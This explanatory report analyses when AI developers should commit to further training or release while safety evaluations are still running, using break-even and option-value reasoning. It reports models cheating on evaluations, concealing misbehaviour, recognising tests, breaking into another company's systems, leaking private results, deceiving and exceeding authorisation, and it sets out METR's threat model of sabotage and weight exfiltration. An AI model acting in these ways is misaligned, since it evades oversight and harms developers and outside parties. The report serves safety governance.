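# Committing to the next training run or release before safety evaluation of the current AI model is finished

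## What is decided while a model is still being tested

Companies that train the most capable AI models test each new one for dangerous abilities and unsafe behaviour before they sell access to it. While the tests run, the company has to decide whether to start the next training run and whether to give customers the launch date they want. The researchers have the next run ready, and the thousands of linked chips that trained the current model will soon sit idle unless it starts. Waiting means paying for those idle chips and perhaps losing ground to a competitor, even if the tests find nothing wrong. But a company that goes ahead is building on a model it does not yet understand, and the tests may still find something bad.

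The lead model is the model whose safety evaluation is still under way. A follow-on run is a later training run that builds on the lead model, its methods or its outputs. The overlap is the period when work on a follow-on run proceeds before the evaluation is finished. A commitment is any step that can't be reversed without losing money or time or reducing safety, such as signing a contract, starting a run or releasing a model.

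### The life of a model

During pretraining, the first and usually longest phase, the model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data. It then goes through reinforcement learning (RL), in which it tries tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. Internal deployment comes next, when the developer's own staff and systems use the model, often to write code. A limited release gives access to selected outside customers, and a general release opens the model to everyone.

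METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compares the published safety policies of twelve developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The policies typically call for evaluations during training, before deployment and after it. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI added a check before internal deployment. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it, and OpenAI restricted its use for a period before making it broadly available inside the company as a coding agent.

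In practice, testers often work on a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from some point in training, while the developer is still changing the model. Testing can also continue after launch. Outside experts tested GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024, but OpenAI launched it on 13 May.

### What the tests measure

Tests of dangerous capabilities measure how much harm the model could do, either through misuse or by acting on its own. The most common concerns in the policies METR compared are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The developer sets a threshold and compares the model's score with it. For example, one of OpenAI's biology tests has 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. OpenAI set the threshold at 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile scores, and Astra scored about 56%. Astra exceeded the thresholds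 on three of four such tests once OpenAI counted refusals as successes, so the company treated it as "High" in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. OpenAI calls such scores a lower bound because better prompting or longer runs might reveal more capability.

Alignment tests check whether the model does what its developer and users intend when it could do otherwise. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff with Astra and with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, put Astra through simulated cybersecurity exercises, and the model acted maliciously against targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in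 2 of 500 runs.

Alignment results are harder to trust than capability results because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning contained references to being evaluated in 41% of samples at one high setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence of alignment or misalignment.

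The third thing tested is the strength of the safeguards that limit what users can get from a model: trained refusals, automated filters, and the suspension of suspicious accounts. Testers try to get around them with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cyber jailbreaks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Safeguards often change up to the last days before launch, which makes them hard for outsiders to check. For example, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards, but UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration.

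Some tests do not yield a usable answer. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated so often that the estimate depended on how METR treated the attempts in which it cheated. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted them as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these numbers robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. A developer that waits for an evaluation may therefore get only a range of estimates and a judgement.

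### How an evaluation can end

One of the four possible results of an evaluation is that the model is cleared and the developer goes ahead with its existing protections. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, comes close to this. Anthropic gave it the same safeguards as an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, except for one that it loosened.

A model may be cleared for release with added safeguards. OpenAI treated the GPT-5.6 models as High in both cybersecurity and biology and released them with protections built for that level. Astra reached the higher Critical level in cybersecurity, which means it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it too, but with stronger safeguards, and limited access to its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

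A hold stops the work until the protections or the evidence improve. Astra was partly on hold for several weeks in the summer of 2026, before its release. The last possible result is that the developer abandons the model. Under Meta's 2025 policy, as METR quotes it, Meta will stop development if a model reaches the critical risk threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk.

One model can get different results in different fields. Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and below High in AI self-improvement, so saying that a model "passed" rarely covers everything the developer learned.

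### How long testing takes

Developers seldom publish the length of their own evaluations, but they sometimes say how long outside testers had. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects these statements from system cards (the safety reports developers publish with a model) and testers' reports. An AI model did much of the research. Miclchen spot-checked it and advises readers to consult the originals. The table combines entries from that list with the figure for Astra from OpenAI's system card.

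| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio (biosecurity nonprofit) | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |

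Under the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for evaluating most serious risks. Only the testing of GPT-5 came near that. METR received access four weeks before the release and spent three of them on its evaluation. Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

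The sample includes only cases that someone disclosed, so it can't prove that testing has become shorter. But it shows no sign that outside testers got more time as the models became more capable, and developers have commercial reasons to keep the tests short.

The outside tests are only part of the wait. OpenAI determined on 7 August 2026 that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, confirmed this on 1 September and began the release on 3 September. It spent most of those 27 days building and testing protections. A developer with an idle cluster therefore waits days or weeks if the results are good, and with no fixed end date if they are bad.

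### Why a model can be dangerous before its release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, argues that merely possessing a powerful AI model or using it internally can put the public at risk. Testing before release makes more sense for a product like a car, which endangers mainly the people who use it and threatens nobody on the road while it is still in the factory.

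METR describes three routes to harm. A thief could steal the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, or the methods used to produce them. An employee could secretly misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons. The model, working as an agent with access to company systems, could pursue goals that nobody intended. It could sabotage research, copy its own weights out of the company or manipulate people into helping it. METR adds that a model could do this even during training. All of these harms can happen before public release, so a test just before release comes too late to prevent them.

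The argument applies to training in particular because, even after a company stops a training run, someone can still steal the weights it has produced. Withdrawing a model from the public, by contrast, ends the risk of misuse by outside customers, and stopping its use inside the company ends the risks of that use.

METR considers testing before release necessary but insufficient. It asks developers, before training a model, to forecast what it will be able to do. It also asks them to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, and to secure the weights of their existing models before developing more powerful ones. It wants closer monitoring of internal use and more disclosure to the public.

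The third route has since led to actual harm. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents that were running a cybersecurity evaluation compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The harm came from the testing itself, with no customer involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) then conceded that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. The other two routes, theft and misuse by employees, remain plausible but are less well documented. For these, METR offered a comparison with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology but no actual cases.

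The size of the danger also depends on what the model can do. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it still considered limited capability a more important barrier to catastrophic loss of control than alignment. If the next run will probably produce only a slightly better version of a model the company already guards well, it adds little risk of this kind. A run that may cross a capability threshold could add much more, and the danger begins as soon as a checkpoint has the new capability, which may happen in the middle of the run.

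The same evaluation found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly. This somewhat reassured METR, because it showed that OpenAI could catch such conduct. If later models appear to misbehave much less, training may have either improved their behaviour or taught them to avoid detection. METR says that a traditional evaluation before deployment cannot determine which, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. A company that trains its next model from one with unresolved faults may therefore get a successor that scores better but is harder to evaluate.

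### More training and wider access

The company with the idle cluster can make two kinds of commitment. It can commit to more training by starting the follow-on run or booking capacity for it. It can also commit to wider access by letting its staff, then selected customers, then the public use the lead model, or by promising any of them a date for access.

Safety policies treat deployment and development separately. Of the twelve that METR compared in March 2025, eight stated conditions for halting deployment and seven stated conditions for halting development. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had both. Amazon and Naver had conditions for deployment only, and Magic, a small developer of coding models, had them for development only. Under the OpenAI policy that METR quotes, the company could deploy a model only if its remaining risk, after safeguards, was "medium"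 or lower, but it could continue developing a model whose remaining risk was "high".

The two commitments also need different protections. Refusals, filters and account bans guard against misuse by outside users but do little to stop a thief or a model that misbehaves during training. Those dangers call for isolated computing environments, encrypted checkpoints and monitoring of the run. Wider access creates risks that security in the training cluster can't remove. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it still rated the risk from misalignment as low but noted that general availability had opened new pathways to harm.

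The decisions to release a model and to start a follow-on run also rely on different evidence. The developer can test a model before releasing it, but the model from a follow-on run does not exist yet, so the developer has to predict its behaviour from the lead model and smaller runs. OpenAI made the two decisions separately in 2026. It restarted a large RL run on 28 August, began to release Astra six days later, and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs at the start of September.

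A bad test result for the lead model can therefore count against either the release or the next training run and have little bearing on the other. If testers find that a filter lets through too many dangerous requests, the release has to wait, but the next run may be no more dangerous than before. If they find that the model has learned to deceive its graders, the training method may be at fault, and a later run that uses the same method is likely to reproduce the deception.

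## Which commitments can be undone, and at what cost

The next training run and a release each involve a series of decisions. For a training run, the developer plans it, tests ideas on small models, buys data, reserves chips and electricity, and starts pretraining and later RL. For a release, staff begin to use the lead model, the company announces a date, customers sign contracts, and finally the public gets access. A developer can take some of these steps while safety tests are still running and leave the rest until it has the results. Which steps it should take early depends largely on how difficult and expensive they would be to undo.

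Reversing a commitment can mean stopping the work, recovering the money or undoing the effects, and one of these can be easy while another is hard. A company that cancels a large chip order may lose a lot of money, but it has harmed nobody. It can take a public model offline within minutes and refund every customer, but it can't take back any help that criminals have already got from the model.

Developers rarely publish what they pay to cancel a contract or restart a run, so the grades in this table are estimates based on how each step works.

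| Step | How fast it stops | What it costs to reverse | Who bears the cost | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and small experiments | At once | Some staff time and chip time | Developer | Very low |
| Buying data | At once, before delivery | The price, though a later run can use the data | Developer | Low |
| Reserving chips and power | Months or years, depending on the contract | Possibly very large sums, but no loss of safety | Developer, sometimes the supplier | High, in money only |
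| Starting pretraining | Seconds | Chip time since the last usable checkpoint | Developer | Low to medium |
| Starting RL | Seconds | The same, plus any damage the model did with its tools | Developer, sometimes outsiders | Medium |
| Training on the lead model's data or grades | Seconds | Tracing every use, then retraining | Developer, later the successor's users | High |
| Internal deployment | Minutes to hours | Lost productivity and a review of the model's work | Developer, sometimes outsiders | Medium |
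| Announcing a date | One announcement | Embarrassment, and plans that customers must change | Developer and customers | Low |
| Signing customers | The notice period | Refunds, penalties and disruption | Developer and customers | High |
| Opening the interface to the public | Minutes | Lost revenue, broken products and any misuse so far | Developer, users and the public | High |
| Publishing the weights | Never | No payment can reverse it | The public | Impossible |

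When a company reverses a decision, other people may bear some of the losses. If a small experiment fails, the developer loses its own money. If it withdraws a public model, its customers have to rewrite their products, and people who never used the model may already have suffered from its misuse. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore underestimate the total losses involved in undoing a release.

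### Stopping the work

During a training run, the developer saves checkpoints at intervals, along with the state of the training process. If it stops the run, it can resume from the last checkpoint and lose only the computation done since then. If it finds that something went wrong earlier, it can return to an older checkpoint and repeat more of the work.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central system that OpenAI introduced in November 2026. It halts a research job's model outputs within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The research program may keep running (CIOL, *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*), but it receives no more output from the model.

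OpenAI's Control Room can stop an experiment in 35 seconds, but only once a person or a monitoring system gives the order. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* describes a security incident during a training run in September 2026, before Control Room existed. OpenAI's monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not. Staff were confused about whether to stop it, and someone shut it down by hand two and a half hours later. A faster switch would have helped with the mechanical failure, but the confusion would have remained unless OpenAI had also settled in advance who decides whether to stop a run and on what grounds.

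Detection also takes computing power. In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored. A developer that wants to be able to stop a run in time has to keep monitoring throughout the run, even if it never needs to stop.

Restarting can take much longer than stopping, because a developer that stopped for safety reasons has to fix something first. After the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI paused research jobs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored more limited code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could resume. By mid-August a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting to move to more secure environments, and OpenAI said the new standards had caused great cost and delays to its research. OpenAI paused training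 again in September and resumed it on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

A developer can also withdraw a model that people are already using. Raj reports that OpenAI's public service runs on more centralised infrastructure than its research and already had systems for taking models down. OpenAI paused internal access to a model built for long-running tasks after staff saw failures that earlier tests had missed. Before restoring limited access, it wrote new tests based on these failures, began monitoring whole sequences of the model's actions and gave users more control, according to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI's staff could manage without the model for a while, but that would have been harder for a hospital or bank that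 had built a service on it.

### Recovering the money

Money spent on small experiments and data is seldom wasted, because the results and data remain useful for a later run. The exception is data that the evaluation gives the developer reason to avoid. For example, if the evaluation finds that the current model learned dangerous biology from a collection of papers, the developer may have to remove those papers before training again.

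Chips and power are the largest expense. A developer has to reserve them long before it needs them and, depending on the contract, may have to pay for them even if it never uses them. While OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run in August 2026, it carried out smaller training runs and evaluations to test the safeguards for the large one. A developer that delays a run can reduce its loss by using the reserved chips for similar work or to serve existing customers, although smaller jobs may not fill a cluster built for one very large run.

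The reservation also lowers the added cost of starting pretraining early. If the company has already paid for chips that would otherwise sit idle, an early start adds mainly electricity and staff time. If the company later abandons the run, it loses that extra spending and the chance to use the chips for other work. A company that has to rent chips by the hour would also lose everything it spent on renting them for the run.

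If a finished model fails because of a fault that arose during RL, the developer can still use the pretrained base model, since RL comes after pretraining. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that OpenAI scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went beyond what users had authorised, but that OpenAI hoped to reuse the base model for further RL runs. If the fault had come from the pretraining data, OpenAI could have reused much less of its work.

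Lost time is harder to recover. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its pause in training put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. The disadvantage is hard to measure from outside, and OpenAI made this claim while arguing for common standards, which would bind its competitors too. The disadvantage is still a reason to start early on work the company can easily abandon.

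A launch date is easy to withdraw if nobody has relied on it yet. How much a withdrawal hurts customers also depends on what they already have. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old when OpenAI abandoned its successor, and thezvi argued that people could do without one edition. A signed contract is harder to undo because the customer may have trained its staff, cancelled an older service or made promises to its own customers, and a refund doesn't cover all of that.

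### Undoing the effects

Withdrawing a model does not reverse what it has already done. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, before OpenAI withdrew staff access to its long-running model, the model had published benchmark results it had been told to keep private. OpenAI could block further access to the model, but anyone who had read the results still knew them.

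The risk of such effects is much greater in RL than in pretraining, because a model in RL may run programs and use other tools. OpenAI considered RL runs and internal deployments its highest-risk work because they can combine an advanced model with tools, sensitive systems and network access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) now recommends training frontier models with no live internet access. Cutting off that access makes an RL run easier to undo, since most of what the model does stays inside an environment that the developer can delete.

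Other effects build up inside the company, because the lead model can help to train its successor. It may write training data, such as worked solutions to programming problems, and the successor learns to produce similar text, including any bad habits in it. For example, if the lead model sometimes claims in its solutions to have tested code that it never ran, the successor learns to say it has tested its code whether or not it has. The developer can filter the data, but the filter will remove only the faults it can detect.

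The lead model can also pass on faults by grading its successor. In RL, it may judge which of the successor's attempts earn a reward. If it accepts a false claim of success, the successor earns a reward and becomes more likely to make such claims again. The successor may therefore become less honest than the grader, even if the grader's only fault is failing to spot false claims. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 address this problem. The guidelines advise developers not to reward a model for reaching a high score by unintended means, and to adjust graders to penalise it.

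To remove a fault that a successor inherited from an earlier model, the developer has to find and discard all the data and grades that came from the earlier model, go back to a checkpoint from before their first use, and train again from there. If the earlier model's data was used from the first day of pretraining, no such checkpoint exists and the developer must start over. The work grows with time, because the successor may meanwhile have written training data for a third model.

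*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the guidelines OpenAI published in September, calls for traceability. According to a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, a developer should be able to identify easily all downstream uses of a misaligned model, such as data generation and grading, so that it can remove the effects of the model's outputs if necessary. The guidelines also recommend keeping records of agents' actions in storage that nobody can alter. OpenAI says it has begun to put the recommendations into practice. Such records cost little compared with a training run, but a developer has to start keeping them before it knows whether anything is wrong.

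Even good records of data and grades would miss some of the lead model's influence. Transformer notes that models in internal use increasingly shape and monitor the development of their successors. OpenAI had disclosed that the share of its computing power that went to writing internal AI code grew a hundredfold in six months. Transformer warns that a capable model could use this position to sabotage research, though ordinary mistakes in the code are a more likely problem. Both are hard to undo because people and models keep rewriting the code and building on the results. The September guidelines cover only RL training, not internal deployment, where much of this code originates.

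### Why nobody can recall published weights

While a developer keeps a model's weights private, users have to send their requests to the developer's computers, and the developer can refuse to answer. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own hardware. The developer can take down the download page, but the copies remain. The developer can no longer close an abusive user's account or make anyone install a correction, and users can retrain the model to remove its refusals.

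In July 2025, OpenAI indefinitely postponed the release of an open-weight model, one that people could download for free, to carry out more safety checks. It had already delayed the launch before. Rambler, a Russian news site, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that the company could not take the model back after releasing it. Aidan Clark, a vice-president for research, thought the model was phenomenal but said the team needed more time. OpenAI could end the postponement whenever it liked, so it lost time and suffered some embarrassment but could still release the model.

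A company can also lose control of weights it has not published. In August 2022, Stability AI gave researchers the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and somebody leaked them before the public release later that month. Hosted access, which lets people use a model without receiving its weights, is a safer trial because the company can monitor use and withdraw the model. But withdrawal works only while nobody outside the company has a copy of the weights. A developer planning a trial of several months should make sure its security will hold for that long.

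Stopping a training run also achieves less if the model has been stolen, because deleting the developer's checkpoints does not remove the stolen copy. If the model may cross a new threshold for dangerous capabilities, the developer should not treat the run as easy to undo until its security is adequate for that threshold.

### Which steps to take first

While the tests are running, a developer should start with the steps that save the most time relative to the cost of undoing them. It can rank the steps by dividing the estimated days each would save by the estimated cost of reversing it if the results were bad.

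Suppose, with invented numbers, that the safety results are due in 28 days. Small experiments and data preparation would save 10 days and cost $0.5 million to abandon, or 20 days saved per million dollars. Pretraining could then run for the remaining 18 days and would cost $9 million to abandon, or 2 days per million. Training on data written by the lead model would save another 5 days, but if that model proved faulty, the company would have to spend $25 million on retraining, or 0.2 days per million. The company should begin with the experiments, consider pretraining next, and wait for the results before training on the lead model's data.

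The developer can use the ranking to decide where to start, but how far down the list to go also depends on how likely a bad result is and how much a day's delay matters. The developer should also check which evaluation result would make it reverse each step. For example, if the lead model turns out to deceive its graders, any data it has written is in doubt.

The ranking should leave out steps that nobody could reverse and steps where a mistake would mainly harm outsiders, because the developer has no sensible cost to divide by. The developer should wait for the evaluation results before it publishes weights or gives the public a model whose dangerous abilities it has not yet measured. Waiting has option value, because the developer can still release the model later but can never withdraw published weights.

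A developer can also make a step easier to undo, and so take it earlier. It can save a checkpoint just before adding a new source of data, run RL without internet access, or tell customers which quarter to expect a model in but not the exact day. In the example, the lead model could write its data in a sealed environment during the 28 days, and the company could store the data separately without training on it. The company saves most of the 5 days if the evaluation results are good, and deletes the data if they are bad.

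## How to calculate whether waiting is worth it

A developer can make two mistakes while the safety tests are running. It can wait for results that turn out to be good, or start the next training run and then get bad results. A short formula compares how bad these mistakes would be.

### The break-even rule

Suppose the evaluation takes T weeks and each week of delay costs the developer d. Waiting for the results then costs Td. The weekly cost d includes profit lost because the next model arrives later, and the value of unused chip time. If the chips can do other useful work in the meantime, d is smaller.

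The chance that the results will make the developer stop or change the follow-on run is p. It is lower than the chance of any bad results, because some faults delay only the release. If the developer would go ahead with the run whatever the results, p is zero and waiting achieves nothing.

L is the money the developer loses if it has to stop or change a run it has already started, excluding payments it would owe anyway, such as rent for reserved chips. H is the harm, in money, that waiting would have avoided, averaged over the cases in which the results are bad. It includes harm to people outside the company.

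If the results are good, which has a chance of 1 − p, an early start saves Td. If they are bad, an early start costs L + H, and it saves no time either if the developer has to throw the work away and begin again. On average, an early start is therefore better than waiting only if

(1 − p)Td > p(L + H)

At the break-even probability the two sides are equal, and committing now is exactly as good as waiting. Solving for p gives

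p = Td / (Td + L + H)

The developer should start early if it thinks a bad result is less likely than this, and otherwise wait.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the evaluation lasts four weeks and each week of delay costs $50 million, so Td is $200 million. Stopping the run would waste $300 million. If nobody else would be harmed, the break-even probability is 200 / 500, or 40%. If waiting would also avoid $1.5 billion of harm to others, it falls to 200 / 2,000, or 10%. A developer that puts the chance of a bad result at 20% should start early in the first case and wait in the second.

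Sometimes the developer can repair a fault and keep most of the work, so starting early saves the time whatever the evaluation finds. The break-even probability is then Td / (L + H), which is 67% without the harm and 11% with it. Whether the work would survive a bad result therefore matters a lot when only money is at stake, but very little when the possible harm is large.

### Committing to part of the run

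The developer may be able to start with a small part of the run, especially if its contracts let it split the payments. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that starting this part would still save the whole four weeks, would harm nobody, and would waste only $60 million if the evaluation result were bad. The break-even probability of a bad result is then 200 / 260, or 77%, so the developer should start this part unless a bad result is more likely than that.

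Few first steps save the whole delay. If this one saved only two of the four weeks, its break-even probability would be 100 / 160, or 62.5%, still well above the 40% for the whole run. A higher break-even probability means that a step beats waiting over a wider range of odds, but not that it is the best choice. The table compares the average gain over waiting, in millions of dollars, for a run that couldn't harm anyone.

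| Chance of a bad result | Whole run | First part, saves four weeks | First part, saves two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 148 | 68 |
| 30% | 50 | 122 | 52 |
| 50% | −50 | 70 | 20 |
| 80% | −200 | −8 | −28 |

If starting only the first part of the run saves just two weeks, a developer that puts the chance of a bad result at 20% does better to commit to the whole run. At 30%, starting only the first part is slightly better. At 50%, committing to the whole run is worse than waiting, but the first part is still worth starting.

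The same comparison works for a release, but the formula has to account for harm growing with the number of people who have access.

### When the evaluation can miss a fault

The examples so far assume that the evaluation finds every fault. Suppose, in another invented example, that the lead model has a 20% chance of having a fault that the follow-on run would inherit. The costs, including the $1.5 billion of harm, are the same as before, so the break-even probability is 10%. If the evaluation always finds the fault, p is 20% and the developer should wait. If it finds the fault only 40% of the time, p is 40% of 20%, or 8%, and the developer should start early.

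The model is equally dangerous in both cases. Waiting is less useful with the weak test because it would probably miss the fault, and the developer would then start the run anyway, four weeks later. A low p may therefore mean either that the model is probably sound or that the test is poor. With the weak test, there is still a 12% chance that the model has the fault and nobody finds it, whether or not the developer waits.

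The developer can calculate the value of a better test by adding up the delay, the wasted money and the harm. Assume that a fault the test misses does $1.5 billion of harm whether the run starts now or later.

| | Average cost of starting early | Average cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Test that finds 40% of faults | $340 million | $380 million |
| Test that finds every fault | $400 million | $200 million |

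Starting early is the cheaper choice with the weak test, at an average cost of $340 million. The perfect test makes waiting cheaper, at $200 million, so it is worth up to $140 million more than the weak test to the developer and the public together. Each extra week costs $50 million, so the perfect test would still be worth using if it took almost three weeks longer.

A test can also raise false alarms, which make an early start riskier because the developer may have to stop a run that had nothing wrong with it. Stopping that run prevents no harm, so the developer should count only L for a false alarm and leave out H. If the perfect test also raised an alarm for one in ten sound models, p would rise from 20% to 28%, and multiplying the full 28% by L + H would exaggerate the case for waiting.

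These error rates are hard to measure for real evaluations, especially when a model can recognise a test, as Astra often seemed to do. A developer can estimate how often a test misses faults by planting some in a model and counting how many the testers find, but faults that arise on their own may be harder to find than planted ones.

### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Economists first studied the value of waiting in decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a developer who can build now or later but can never restore what the building destroys. If the developer will later know more about what the undisturbed land is worth, waiting has a benefit. Claude Henry reached the same idea independently that year. This benefit is called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information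 gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The OECD's conditions for it are that the future is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible, and there is a chance to learn more.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar theory for companies in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. A company that could build a factory holds something like a financial option, because it has the right but not the obligation to invest. *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) shows that the two theories are mathematically equivalent. In both, the option value is how much better the decision-maker does on average by learning first and then making the best choice in each case than by making the single choice that looks best on average today. This value is never negative, because the decision-maker can always ignore what they learn.

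An invented example shows how this fits the break-even rule. Suppose a follow-on run would earn $600 million if the lead model is sound and lose $300 million if it is faulty, and each is equally likely. Starting now would earn $150 million on average, so a developer that looked only at the average would start. If it waited, it would earn $600 million half the time and drop the run the other half, for an average of $300 million before counting the cost of delay. The option value is the difference, $150 million. The delay would cost $200 million if the results are good, or $100 million on average. This is less than the option value, so the developer should wait, even though starting now would be profitable on average.

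If the chance of a fault is 30%, the option value falls to $90 million and the average cost of delay rises to $140 million, so the developer should start the run. These answers agree with the 40% break-even probability. When a run looks profitable on average, the right-hand side of the rule, p(L + H), is the option value, and the left-hand side is the cost of keeping the option.

Irreversibility alone is not a reason to wait. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) points out that Arrow and Fisher never claimed it was, and that immediate development can be the right choice even when more information is coming. If a developer's calculation already includes the value of what the evaluation may reveal, it should not add a separate bonus for "flexibility", since this would count the same benefit twice. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed that the option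 value can't exceed the value of the information, so keeping the choice open until the evaluation ends is worth little if the evaluation will reveal little.

There is a stronger case for some development if the decision-maker can learn only by going ahead. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where an oil company finds out whether a site holds enough oil by drilling exploratory wells. By contrast, biologists can study the medicinal value of plants in a forest without anyone cutting the forest down.

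A developer can evaluate the lead model without starting the next run, just as someone can study a forest without clearing it. But finding out whether a new training method works at a larger scale requires training something. Fisher and Hanemann then ask how much development is needed to get the information. If a $5 million run would reveal the same problem as a $300 million run, the need to learn justifies only the smaller run.

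### When slow projects favour an early start

The case for waiting can be weaker when a project takes years to build. Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello modelled an electricity company that has to decide when to build power plants without knowing how fast demand will grow (*Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, 2000). When a plant took one year to build, greater uncertainty about demand delayed the start by up to about a year. When it took eight years, greater uncertainty made the company start slightly earlier. They report that a 1996 model by Bar-Ilan and Strange gave a similar result about timing.

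A company that can build quickly can wait for demand to appear and then meet it, so its main worry is an expensive plant that nobody needs. If building takes eight years, the company also has to worry about running short, because it can't catch up once demand has risen. This second worry is a reason to start early, and it may cancel out the first, which is a reason to wait. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, modified the 1996 model and found that with a long enough delay, more uncertainty first increases investment and then reduces it. A long building time can therefore favour an early start, but it doesn't always.

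For an AI developer, this argument applies mainly to reserving chips and power. A developer that waited for every evaluation before reserving any might have nowhere to train its next model. The argument is much weaker for the training run itself, which can begin soon after the results arrive if the chips are ready. Starting a training run too early can also harm other people, while the power company loses only money if it builds a plant too early, and a long construction time doesn't reduce the harm from the training run.

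A developer can also lose more by waiting when it has rivals. However, *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) finds that in a research race where results arrive late, competitors may still take breaks from investing.

### What safety research during a pause can add

In the break-even formula, waiting gives the developer the test results but changes nothing else. The developer could also spend the time on safety research that makes later models less dangerous. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out when this research makes a pause worthwhile. Gan models a laboratory that divides its growing computing power among serving customers, making its models more capable, and doing safety research. At full speed, the laboratory takes 18 months to get from an AI that fully automates software engineering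 to one that outperforms top human experts at almost all intellectual work. The danger in the model is that people permanently lose control of AI.

Some of the danger comes from operating the current model, and this continues during a pause. The rest comes from training a more capable model, and this stops. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both in every later month. Gan calculates the value of a month's pause as

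mA − w

Pausing makes a catastrophe less likely if mA is larger than w. Here A is the total danger still ahead, m is the share of that danger that a month of safety research removes, and w is the danger of keeping the current model in use for another month.

At the start, A is 1.386, which corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. With m at 0.086 and w at 0.002, a month's pause is worth 0.117. By Gan's formulas, it would reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 72%. Later in the period, the current model is more dangerous and less danger lies ahead for new knowledge to reduce, so a pause stops being worthwhile at 15.9 months. That limit becomes 16.7 months if the laboratory moves the computing power it frees into safety research, or 14.8 months if it gives all its computing power to customers.

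Pausing for 12 months at the start and using the freed computing power for safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Pausing later is noticeably better only if more capable models make safety research more productive and early knowledge also becomes outdated. In one such case, the best time to begin the pause is after 9.2 months, but this is only slightly better than pausing at the start, with a 27% chance of catastrophe instead of 30%.

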